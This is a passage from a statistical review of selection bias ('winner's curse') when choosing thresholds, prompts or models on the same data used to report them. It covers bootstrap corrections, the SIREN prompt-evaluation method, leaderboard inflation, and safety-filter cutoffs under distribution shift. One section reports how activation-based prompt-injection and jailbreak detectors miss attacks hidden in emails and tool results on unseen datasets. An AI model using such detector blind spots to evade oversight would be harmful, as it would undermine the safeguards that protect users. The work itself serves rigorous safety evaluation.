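León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, calculated how much bias a related correction removes. For every resample, whichever candidate wins it, their correction compares the winner's result with the same candidate's result in the original data. It then subtracts the average difference. In large samples, when all candidates are exactly tied, this removes 1/√2 (about 71%) of the bias on average, regardless of the number of candidates or how their errors are correlated.

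The figure of 71% arises because a resampled result contains both the luck of the original runs and the luck of the resampling, which have the same variance. Their sum has twice that variance and √2 times the standard deviation, so the winner of a resample is too good by √2 times the original bias. On average, half of this excess comes from the resampling, and the correction removes only that half, which is √2/2, or about 71%, of the original bias.

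When the candidates truly differ, the shortfall shrinks and then turns into a slight over-correction. For two filters with independent errors and standard errors of 1.7 points, León and Anderson's formula gives these results in percentage points:

| True gap between the filters | Bias before correction | Average correction | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
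| 3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.12 |

For the ten filters that all truly miss 6%, the average reported rate rises from 3.4% to 5.2%, which removes most of the false margin. But 5.2% is so close to the 5% limit that many of these filters would still appear to pass.

Rosenkranz's version removes less of the bias near a tie, because it counts only the resamples in which the original leader comes first again. It leaves out those in which the runner-up overtakes the leader, where much of the resampling luck occurs. For two equally good filters with independent errors, a normal approximation gives an average correction of about 52% of the bias.

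The same approximation applies to the simulated trials. With the weaker biomarker, 40 patients per arm and the largest-effect rule, the two cutoffs are nearly tied. Rosenkranz's correction lowers the average estimate at the 0.6 cutoff from 0.18 to about 0.13. The correction is useful because it brings the average below the decision boundary of 0.15, but the true effect is 0.09, so nearly half of the bias remains.

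### Scoring each choice on the runs left out

A bootstrap resample of 200 runs repeats some runs and leaves out about 73. The developer can score the threshold chosen on each resample using the left-out runs, which did not influence the choice. Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 to correct the bias from choosing the best of many machine-learning configurations.

As with cross-validation, the average score on the left-out runs measures the selection procedure, not the particular filter the developer will release. It is usually slightly too pessimistic because each resample contains only about 127 distinct runs.

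Thomas and Bornkamp (2016), in *Comparing Approaches to Treatment Effect Estimation for Subgroups in Clinical Trials*, tested two ways to use the left-out patients. They simulated trials with 50 or 500 patients and 5, 10 or 30 biomarkers, each with three possible cutoffs. They simulated 5,000 trials per scenario, with 100 resamples per trial.

Their gap method subtracts from the naive estimate the average difference between the winner's result in the resample and its result in the left-out patients. The 0.632 estimator takes a weighted average, with 36.8% on the naive estimate and 63.2% on the average left-out result. The 63.2% is the share of patients who appear in a typical resample.

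The gap method always underestimated the effect. Its estimates were even below the average effect for all patients, and its overall error was sometimes larger than with no correction. The 0.632 estimator did well. It was slightly too low when the treatment worked well and slightly too high when the effect was small or zero, though it overestimated by less than the naive estimate did.

The gap method over-corrects because it counts the resampling luck twice. When a resample includes more of the runs that favour a filter, fewer of those runs are left out. The filter's result on the left-out runs is then too low by about as much as its result on the resample is too high. Near an exact tie, the method therefore removes twice 71% of the bias, or 141%.

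The next table compares the methods for two filters with independent errors that both truly miss 6%. The figures come from the normal approximation.

| Method | Share of the bias removed | Average reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 0% | 5.1% |
| Rosenkranz's correction | 52% | 5.5% |
| 0.632 estimator | 63% | 5.7% |
| León and Anderson's correction | 71% | 5.7% |
| Left-out results alone | 100% | 6.0% |
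| Gap method | 141% | 6.4% |

The left-out results are exactly right here only because both possible winners have the same true miss rate. For a safety margin, a pessimistic error is less dangerous, but the gap method can reject a filter that is good enough.

### Selection by a pass limit

The gap method has also corrected too little. Grinde, Arbet and colleagues used a version of it in genetics in *Illustrating, Quantifying, and Correcting for Bias in Post-hoc Analysis* (2017). They tested whether a whole gene was linked to a disease, and estimated the effects of its individual variants only if the gene passed. In simulated studies of 1,500 people with the disease and 1,500 without, the correction roughly halved the average bias of these estimates.

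The selection rule can explain the difference. Thomas and Bornkamp picked the best of many subgroups, while Grinde and colleagues kept every gene that passed a fixed limit. A gene with no real effect passes only with a lot of luck. Every resample starts from this lucky data, where the gene already meets the limit, so it can pass again with little or no further luck.

Release gates select in the same way. Suppose a filter misses 8% of harmful outputs but passes a 5% limit because it misses only nine of 200 in testing, a measured rate of 4.5%. In the bootstrap resamples that also pass, with ten misses or fewer, the miss rate averages 3.8%. Rosenkranz's correction gives 2 × 4.5 − 3.8, or 5.2%. This is just over the limit, so the filter now fails, but the estimate is still 2.8 points below the true rate. If the filter had passed with no misses, every resample would also have none, and the correction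 would be zero.

The largest-group rule of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. With the weaker biomarker and 40 patients per arm, the estimate for the group above 0.3 averages 0.29 when the group qualifies, although the true effect is 0.08. The bootstrap correction averages 0.07, a third of the bias, and reaches at most about 0.11, when the group only just qualifies. The corrected estimate still averages about 0.22, well above the boundary of 0.15. This calculation too is a normal approximation, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on the bootstrap to correct a margin after a pass/fail decision.

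### Many cutoffs on the same runs

All candidates have to share the same resampled runs. Otherwise the correction ignores the correlation between their errors.

Morrison and Simon simulated trials of 200 patients and compared the treatment effect above and below each of 100 cutoffs on one biomarker. They built confidence intervals with two kinds of bootstrap. For the parametric bootstrap, they simulated each estimate from a normal distribution and assumed that the estimates were independent. For the non-parametric bootstrap, they resampled the patients and recalculated all 100 estimates each time.

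The parametric intervals contained the true value far too rarely, because treating neighbouring cutoffs as independent makes the simulated bias much too large. The intervals built by resampling patients had close to the intended 90% coverage for the top-ranked cutoffs.

Ordinary uncorrected intervals also did well in this test, perhaps because the overlap left little selection bias to correct. In another simulation, with 1,000 features in correlated groups of ten, the parametric bootstrap worked well even at a correlation of 0.8. The failure therefore seems to require much stronger overlap, which nested cutoffs have. Morrison and Simon measured the coverage of intervals, so their results don't show how well either bootstrap corrects the estimate.

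Rosenkranz's correction also has difficulty when the grid of cutoffs is fine, because few resamples give exactly the same cutoff as the original data. In the search for the highest cutoff with at most ten misses in 200, only about one resample in eight gives the same cutoff. The corrected miss rate is then 5.2%, while the true rate averages 5.5%. The order-statistic rule avoids this problem because it needs no resampling.

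### Alignment and fixedness

León and Anderson studied a broader search, for a subgroup of patients whom a treatment harms. Their method first calculates how much each patient influences each candidate subgroup's estimate. A resample only changes how often each patient counts, so one matrix multiplication approximates the new estimates without repeating the full analysis. In their examples, this was about 670 to 1,710 times faster than a full bootstrap, even with five times as many draws. The shortcut is exact for simple averages such as a miss rate.

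The method matches the full bootstrap in large samples under two conditions. León and Anderson call this match "exact", but both methods still leave part of the bias near a tie.

Alignment means that the selection rule ranks the candidates by the same measure that the developer reports. Suppose the developer picks the filter with the best F1 score and then reports its miss rate. F1 also depends on false alarms, so a filter can win without an especially lucky miss rate. A correction that repeats the choice by miss rate would subtract the bias of a different selection rule from the one the developer used. León and Anderson's solution is to rank the candidates again by the reported measure and adopt the new winner. The developer could also apply the F1 rule in every resample and record the winner's miss rate, which takes a full bootstrap.

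Fixedness means that the list of candidates stays the same in every resample. A list of ten finished filters meets this condition. The condition fails if the developer reads the missed outputs, writes new filters to catch them and tests these on the same 200 runs. The developer would have written different filters after seeing different runs, and resampling only the final choice leaves out this source of chance variation.

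The list also has to include the candidates the developer dropped. If the developer tried 50 filters, kept the best ten and then chose among those, all on the same runs, each resample has to start from all 50.

León and Anderson tested their correction with three search methods on simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect in the subgroup of interest. Forest search goes through a preset list of subgroups, while the other two methods use a fitted model to propose candidates. The table shows how far the average hazard ratio in the flagged subgroup was from its true value.

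| Search method | Naive estimate | León and Anderson's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Forest search (fixed list) | +63% | −6.6% |
| DINA (list from a model) | +58% | +6.5% |
| Causal forest (list from a model) | +57% | −9.8% |

The full bootstrap gave similar results on the fixed list, but its estimates were about 25% too low for the two methods with changing lists. This supports the fixedness condition, although León and Anderson's correction still did well when the condition was not met.

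The correction did not change how often the search raised a false alarm. The three methods flagged a harmful subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of these trials, although there was none. Likewise, correcting a margin only changes the figure that a developer reports for a filter, and doesn't make the developer less likely to adopt a bad one.

The two methods agreed less closely on real data. In a breast-cancer trial, the full bootstrap gave a corrected hazard ratio of 1.94 for the subgroup from forest search, and the faster method gave 1.44. For the subgroup from DINA, the corrected ratios were 0.89 and 1.11, so only one indicated that the treatment did harm. The true values are unknown, but the differences show how uncertain a single corrected estimate can be.

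### Confidence intervals after a correction

A corrected estimate alone is not enough for a gate that requires an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues did not provide corrected confidence intervals for either the bootstrap or ABC, and left them for future work.

Thomas and Bornkamp shifted the ordinary interval to centre it on the corrected estimate. In the worst case, with many biomarkers and no real subgroup, uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true effect less than half the time. Centring the intervals on the 0.632 estimate usually brought coverage close to 90%. The gap method's intervals had coverage below 90% because they were centred on the wrong value.

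León and Anderson calculate an interval from the same draws as their correction, and it includes the uncertainty about which candidate wins. In the simulations above, the interval contained the true effect in the selected subgroup at least 98% of the time. When one candidate is far ahead, the interval approaches twice the width it needs, and the leading filter could fail a gate for that reason. When candidates are nearly tied, the guarantee holds only if the bias left after the correction is small compared with the width of the interval.

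### Selection rules that nobody recorded

Every bootstrap correction repeats the selection rule, so the developer must be able to write the rule down as a procedure. This is often impossible after an informal search, in which someone may have tried a few cutoffs, looked at some of the misses, asked a colleague and stopped when the result seemed good enough. Guessing the rule afterwards is risky because the bias depends on the rule, as the largest-effect and largest-group rules showed.

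Shrinkage methods don't need the rule. They pull every candidate's result towards the overall average, more strongly when the data give little evidence of real differences. Thomas and Bornkamp tested model averaging, which combines the predictions of all candidate models and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. It had less bias than the naive estimates and about the right coverage, and it was roughly 80 times faster than the resampling methods. They also tested the lasso, a regression that shrinks small effects towards zero. It had the smallest overall error when there was little or no effect, but it underestimated large effects, even with many patients.

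Shrinkage has the same weakness as ABC, because it replaces knowledge of the selection rule with an assumption about how much the candidates differ. The discarded candidates' results are the best evidence for that assumption. If the developer kept only the selected candidate's runs, the bootstrap cannot repeat the selection, and the amount of shrinkage is a guess.

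## Experiments with tuned language-model benchmarks

Developers of AI systems often choose a prompt, model version or setting by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026, revised November 2026) examines what happens when the same questions are used both to pick a prompt and to report its accuracy. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of the biomarker studies. The paper proposes a reporting method called SIREN, and its experiments also show how easily selection bias can be confused with a change in what is being estimated.

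### How SIREN works

A tuner is a program that generates many prompts for a language model and tests them. SIREN starts when the tuner has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the tuner returned.
2. Test every prompt on the shortlist on a pool of questions that the tuner didn't use.
3. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Give each prompt a weight based on its accuracy in the scoring half.
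5. Average the prompts' accuracies in the held-out half, using these weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new splits, and average the results. The main experiments used ten splits.

The weights come from the softmax function. If prompt k has accuracy S_k in the scoring half, its weight is:

w_k = exp(S_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(S_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the best prompts. At a very low temperature, almost all the weight goes to the most accurate prompt, which is close to picking a single winner. At a high temperature, the weights are nearly equal. The weights change smoothly with the scores, whereas the choice of a single winner can flip when one answer changes.

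SIREN gets its confidence interval from a multiplier bootstrap. The bootstrap first calculates how much each question contributes to the estimate, both directly through the held-out accuracies and indirectly through the weights. It then multiplies each question's deviation from the average contribution by a random multiplier from a standard normal distribution and adds up the results. Each question has the same multiplier for all prompts and splits, which preserves the correlations between them. Repeating this step 2,000 times with new multipliers shows how much the estimate varies, without the model having to answer any question again.

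### Eleven models and four budgets

Zhang and colleagues used the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts with random search and with DSPy, a framework in which the language model itself writes candidate instructions. The tuner had 100 questions, and the separate evaluation pool had more than 1,000. The researchers tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The shortlist had ten prompts for random search and six for DSPy. The experiments covered 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and budget.

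The experiments compared SIREN with three other estimates. The naive estimate is the highest accuracy on the whole pool. The single split picks a winner on one part of the pool and measures it on the rest. The repeated split does this ten times and averages the results. The table shows how far each estimate was from a common reference value, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Math, random search | Math, DSPy | Law, random search | Law, DSPy |
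|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +3.06 | +1.43 | +1.90 | +1.01 |
| Single split | +1.48 | −0.37 | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Repeated split | +2.25 | +0.67 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| SIREN | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Measured against the reference value, SIREN appears almost exactly right and the naive estimate up to three points too high. The single split also appears to be off by as much as 1.7 points, even though held-out data give an unbiased estimate for whichever prompt wins. Most of this discrepancy comes from the reference value itself.

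### A reference that averages good and bad prompts

The reference is the accuracy of a softmax mixture at temperature 1. Since accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1, a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only e^0.05, or about 1.05, times the weight of a prompt with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which the best prompt would beat even without luck.

For example, suppose again that filter A truly misses 4% of harmful outputs and filter B misses 7%. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 50.7% and 49.3%, so the mixture misses 5.5%. The mixture fails a 5% limit that A alone meets by one percentage point. At a temperature of 0.01, the mixture would miss 4.1%, much closer to A's rate.

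SIREN's close match with the reference is also partly due to how the reference was calculated. Zhang and colleagues applied SIREN's softmax rule to 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores, whereas SIREN uses ten. Since the reference contains no new questions, the match mainly shows that ten splits are enough to approximate the result from 100,000.

Using the mixture as the reference can reverse the verdict on whether tuning helped. Phi-3.5 answered 19.2% of the math questions correctly with its default prompt. After random search on the smallest budget, the prompt that did best on one part of the pool scored 23.3% on the rest. The mixture scored 17.5%, below the default, so the comparison counts "tuning helped" as wrong, though it is probably right for a developer who would use only the winning prompt.

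Across the 176 combinations, the naive estimate agreed with the reference on whether tuning had helped in 109 cases, and SIREN agreed in 167. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that for methods that pick a single winner, differences from the reference are not purely estimation error, and this caveat applies to these counts too.

### How much of the gap is luck

We can roughly separate the two effects by subtracting the repeated-split estimate from the naive one. Both methods pick a single winner, but only the naive one scores it on the questions used to pick it. The difference is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four columns of the table. This probably slightly overstates the effect of luck, because the repeated split uses fewer questions to choose prompts and so chooses worse ones. The rest of the gap, up to 2.3 points, comes from comparing a winner with a mixture.

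The results for different budgets support this. For math with random search, the naive estimate was 5.2 points above the reference on the smallest budget and 2.1 points above it on the largest. Ten equally good prompts with independent errors would produce a bias of about 1.9 points on this many questions, so luck can't explain a gap of 5.2 points. More likely, the small budget left some poor prompts on the shortlist, which pulled down the mixture.

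In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects themselves. They compared each method with its own target, which is a single winner for the naive estimate and a mixture for SIREN. The average error was 0.22 points for the naive estimate and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about whether tuning helped in 165 of the 176 cases.

This doesn't show that the naive estimate is safe. Although they call the targets "fresh-data" targets, they drew the new data sets from the original score table and treated each prompt's accuracy in that table as its true accuracy. If a prompt did well by luck in the original table, that luck counts as real ability. The naive error in this analysis is the best accuracy in the table minus the average accuracy of the prompts that win in the redraws. It can't be negative, and it measures the regret from picking the wrong prompt, not the overstatement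 of the winner's accuracy.

The same assumption makes held-out estimates look too low. If a prompt scores above its full-table accuracy on one half of the questions, it must score below it on the other half. The single-split and repeated-split estimates were therefore 0.66 and 0.44 points too low on average, though they are unbiased when the true value is defined as performance on new questions.

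Luck matters more when there are fewer test items. Another experiment used programming tasks to compare 18 candidate settings for how random a model's output is. With only 64 tasks for reporting, the naive estimate was 2.6 points above the reference and the single-split estimate was 0.1 points above it, so nearly all of the naive estimate's error appears to be luck. A filter test with 200 harmful outputs is closer in size to this experiment than to one with more than 1,000 questions.

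### Simulations with equally good prompts

When every simulated prompt is equally good, the best prompt's true score equals the average, so any upward error in the naive estimate comes from luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 questions of varying difficulty. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula from the theory section, using the correlation of 0.23 that their simulation model implies.

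| Prompts tried | Naive overstatement, points | Predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

SIREN's estimates were within 0.3 points of the truth. The bias also distorts comparisons between teams that do different amounts of tuning. In 94% of the simulations, a system with 50 prompts beat an equally good system with three when each was judged by its best score.

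In a related simulation, ordinary 95% intervals around the winner's score contained the true accuracy 95.7% of the time with one prompt and 49.3% of the time with 50 prompts. The intervals were wider than the variation in the winner's score required, but they were centered about four points too high.

In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues used two prompts of different quality and compared choosing one prompt outright with weighting both by softmax at temperature 0.1. They checked each method's intervals against that method's own target. Coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with softmax weights, but fell to 89.8% with the outright choice when the prompts' true accuracies were roughly four to five points apart.

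At that distance, the better prompt usually wins, but the worse one still wins some of the splits, which lowers the average accuracy. The bootstrap misses this variation because a tiny change in the scores almost never changes the winner, so it underestimated the standard deviation by up to 15%. Coverage was close to 95% both with equal prompts, where a wrong choice doesn't lower accuracy, and with very different prompts, where a wrong choice is rare.

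### What carries over to a release gate

A release gate applies to the one filter that users will get, but SIREN's estimate describes a mixture of filters. It would apply directly only if the developer sent each output to a filter drawn at random in the mixture's proportions. In the example of filters A and B, the mixture's miss rate of 5.5% is too high if the developer releases A and 1.5 points too low if B is selected by luck. A lower temperature brings the mixture closer to the selected filter but makes the weights less smooth, and the interval's guarantee depends on smoothness.

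The coverage problem with a hard choice arises because the repeated-split interval averages over several possible winners. A developer who freezes one filter and tests it once on held-out runs avoids this problem because the exact binomial bound applies to that filter. In contrast, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of routing requests among language models, warns that a bootstrap that keeps the selected model fixed doesn't solve the selection problem.

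SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed. To see how much the tuner varies, Zhang and colleagues reran it with new development questions for one model on the law questions. The mixture from one fixed run scored 0.47 points below the average of the single prompts from repeated runs (95% interval −2.98 to +1.89). That interval is too wide to tell whether one run is a good guide to how the whole tuning procedure performs.

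In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) give a guarantee for choosing a single version of a language model from several candidates. The developer uses one set of runs to propose a floor for each candidate, a score that all but a small share of its outputs should exceed. The developer tests each floor on a fresh set of runs with an exact binomial test and can then pick the candidate with the highest certified floor. All the certified floors, including the winner's, hold together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee covers scores from a fixed panel of automated judges, and Shihab and colleagues note that it does not directly guarantee human safety.

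They correct for the number of candidates with Holm's procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It tests the strongest result first and relaxes the requirement each time a candidate passes. With ten filters tested on 200 harmful outputs against a 5% limit, a filter can miss at most two outputs at first, three once five filters have passed, and four once nine have passed.

### Gains from tuning on new questions

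Other studies from 2026 compare a tuned prompt's gain on the tuning data with its gain on new data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts improved accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the tuning data and 5.2 points on test data. The optimizer also received its successes and failures on the tuning questions, so the 2.7-point difference may partly reflect prompts that fit those questions too closely. We can't separate the effect of this overfitting from that of selection in this comparison.

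The error in a single run can be much larger. In the worst of the eight tuning runs in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the score rose 15.6 points on the selection data but fell 3.2 points on held-out questions. The search in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used just 24 validation tasks. The chosen prompt raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

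The gap between results on tuning data and held-out data is sometimes small. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tuned prompts that extract facts from hospital discharge notes and found that agreement differed only slightly between the 150 notes used for tuning and 150 held-out notes.

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared the chosen prompt with the average one on rows that the search had never used. The chosen prompt scored higher by a median of 1.7 points, so a correction that subtracts the whole gap between the chosen prompt and the average would also remove real improvement.

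### Public leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks many models on the same tasks, so the top score is a naive estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how inflated it is on 14 benchmarks. They used a bootstrap that repeats the whole ranking on resampled tasks, but each resample has fewer tasks than the benchmark. With N tasks and m tasks per resample, the correction is:

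√(m/N) × average of (resample winner's score in the resample − its original score)

Smaller resamples are noisier, so a small lead in the original scores has less influence on which model wins each one. The square root then scales the result back to the full number of tasks. This reduces the ordinary bootstrap's problem near a tie. With 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues drew 268 at a time. For exactly tied models, the calculation that gave 71% for León and Anderson's correction gives √(N/(N + m)), or about 81%, here.

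One test of the correction ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored the winner on the other half. Unlike the comparison with SIREN's mixture, this test scores the same model on both halves. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction, and the average error after it was 0.73 points. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks, so its uncorrected bias would be roughly 1.7 points, smaller by a factor of about √2.

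In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the correction reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error for a single winner fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, so a one-point margin would still be smaller than the typical error.

The table shows the estimated inflation of the top score on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Estimated inflation, points |
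|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 |

Inflation was over three times as large with seven models on 50 tasks as with 173 models on 500 tasks. The top score on SWE-bench Verified increased on 13 occasions in 2025, and seven of these increases were smaller than the 0.90 points of inflation estimated for the February 2026 snapshot.

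This correction covers only models in the results table. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several model variants in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. They identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

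*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated how much a company could gain by reporting the best of 27 variants when all differences between them are noise. In a sample of 4,676 matches, the gain was 32, 45 or 56 Elo points, depending on the evaluation setup. A 56-point lead means winning about 58% of matches.

The gain should be smaller with more votes. The median model had 3,464 votes at launch, and with that many, a rough calculation from voting noise alone gives a gain of about 12 points for the best of 27 variants. The variants may also differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. But Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. If so, users may not benefit even from the real part of the lead.

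"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every submitted score and limit how many private variants a company can test at once, for example to three. If a company tested only three equally good variants in total, the expected gain from reporting the best would be 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for 27 variants. A limit on simultaneous tests is weaker, because the company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. Publishing every score would let others count the variants and correct for the selection of the best one.

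## How thresholds for safety detectors perform on new data

Held-out runs give an unbiased estimate only for new runs of the same kind. If a developer splits 200 harmful outputs at random, both halves come from the same collection. After release, the filter will process other languages, topics and styles of attack, a change in the data that statisticians call distribution shift. Its miss rate on the new data may be very different, and no split of the 200 outputs can show by how much.

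### Luck and distribution shift

The error in a reported miss rate has two parts:

rate in use − naive rate = (rate on similar outputs − naive rate) + (rate in use − rate on similar outputs)

Luck, including the winner's curse, makes the naive rate differ from the true rate on similar outputs, and this difference shrinks as the developer adds runs. Distribution shift creates a further difference between similar outputs and outputs in use, which more runs of the same kind don't reduce. Suppose the chosen filter missed 3.5% in the test, but its true miss rate is 6% on similar outputs and 15% on outputs in use. On average, held-out runs would reveal the 2.5 points due to luck but none of the 9 points due to the shift. The shift can also lower the miss rate, for example if the test attacks were harder than real ones.

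A shift can damage a detector's ranking, its cutoff or both. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff.

Suppose a filter's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless outputs and 3 for harmful ones. A cutoff of 1.36 then misses 5% of the harmful outputs. If every score is one point lower in a new language, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the same cutoff misses 26%. Lowering the cutoff by one point would bring the miss rate back to 5%, but it wouldn't help if the filter could no longer tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

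### Held-out data from the same source

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, used random half splits to measure the winner's curse in a safety detector. They asked Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, whether language models' outputs showed failures such as deception or compliance with a jailbreak. They used 44 benchmarks with 7,193 labelled cases, and each benchmark had 15 to 40 ways of asking the question and combining the answers.

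The best benchmark-specific question, chosen on half of the cases and scored on the other half, beat the best general question by a median of only 0.006 in AUROC (95% interval −0.004 to 0.015). Choosing and scoring on the same cases would have overstated the specific questions' performance by 0.008, more than the gain itself.

Moving the choice of cutoff to held-out data can have a much larger effect. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that screen mathematical proofs before an expert reads them. The program should reject as many invalid proofs as possible, but at most 5% of the valid ones. This limit plays the same role as the 5% limit on a filter's miss rate.

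They compared two methods. In voting, a language model judges the whole proof 16 times, and the score is the number of votes to reject it. Their own method, OSVerify, first lists possible errors and then has a model check each one 16 times. Its score is the highest number of votes that any one possible error receives for being serious.

The main results use cutoffs chosen on the evaluation set itself. For one benchmark, that set was 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems. An appendix reports results with cutoffs set on 100 other valid solutions, using an order-statistic rule at 90% confidence. The table shows the results with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

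| Method and limit | Invalid rejected, cutoff from evaluation set | Invalid rejected, cutoff from held-out solutions | Valid rejected, cutoff from held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 5% | 38.4% | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| OSVerify, 5% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 2 of 50 |
| Voting, 10% | 45.5% | 29.3% | 1 of 50 |
| OSVerify, 10% | 77.9% | 81.0% | 3 of 50 |

At the 5% limit, the held-out cutoff made voting useless. With 100 valid solutions, the rule rejects a proof only if it gets more votes to reject than the second-highest count among those solutions. At least two of the 100 had received all 16 votes to reject, so the rule could not reject any proof.

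Most of this drop probably comes from the stricter order-statistic rule rather than from selection bias. On the evaluation set, only the measured rate had to be within 5%, while the order-statistic rule requires confidence that the true rate is within 5%. The 15-vote cutoff chosen on held-out data for the 10% limit rejected one of the 50 valid test solutions (2%), so it would also have met the evaluation-set rule for the 5% limit.

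The main results average 2,000 random draws of votes, while the appendix uses a single set. At the 5% limit, results varied across draws with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so the higher figures for OSVerify don't mean that held-out data improved it either.

The evaluation set is also too small to confirm a 5% limit. Two rejections among 50 valid solutions give a 95% upper bound of about 12%. If the scores were finely graded and the cutoff were the lowest one that rejects at most two of 50, the true rejection rate would average 3/51, or 5.9%.

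### Leaving out a whole dataset

To measure distribution shift, a developer needs data from more than one source. In a split by dataset, the developer trains and tunes the detector on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this to classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for this test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, but 0.912 on prompts from datasets left out of training. With this many prompts, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

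One likely reason is that many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can then get the right answer by recognizing the dataset, for example because harmless emails all have the same format. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on a dataset that was half malicious, from 94.5% to 69.1%.

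The effect on a fixed cutoff is even clearer. The next table shows errors at a cutoff of 0.5 on some of the left-out datasets.

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks hidden in the results of software tools | 1.1% missed |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 9.2% missed |
| LLMail | Attacks hidden in emails | 28.6% missed |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 57.2% missed |
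| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0.4% false alarms |
| Enron | Business emails | 17.4% false alarms |

This classifier would meet a 5% limit on misses on only one of the six datasets with only malicious prompts, InjecAgent. By comparison, choosing the best of ten equally good filters on 200 runs adds a bias of about 2.6 points. A classifier built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B missed every attack in InjecAgent, so even the good result there depends on the model.

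The cutoff with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on the BIPIA dataset and eight on deepset, but by less than one point on two others. These drops are slightly overstated, because Fomin chose each best cutoff on the same prompts used to score it.

The best cutoffs differ partly because the datasets have different shares of malicious prompts. In BIPIA, 95% of the prompts are malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.976, and a very low cutoff is bound to do well. In deepset, only 37% are malicious, but the best cutoff is still 0.01, apparently because the classifier gave many malicious prompts scores that were too low. A cutoff copied from another dataset can therefore perform poorly because the scores have shifted or because harmful inputs are more or less common.

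### Choosing a new cutoff for new data

If a detector still ranks cases well on new data, a few labels from the new source may be enough to correct the cutoff. Guo and colleagues tested this with Jev's general question. The median F1 was 0.706 with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, 0.793 with a cutoff fitted on ten labelled cases, and 0.822 with cross-validation on two halves of each benchmark.

Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of about 0.9, but its average probability typically differed from a benchmark's actual share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. A method that estimates this share without labels lowered the F1 to between 0.571 and 0.690.

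The gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, where cross-validation raised the median F1 from 0.678 to 0.853. Guo and colleagues call a label validated if it follows mechanically from a known correct answer, or if someone has checked the labelling method against human judgments. On validated labels, the fixed cutoff did slightly better, at 0.721 compared with 0.694 for cross-validation. Fitting on ten labels also lowered the F1 on validated labels by 0.025.

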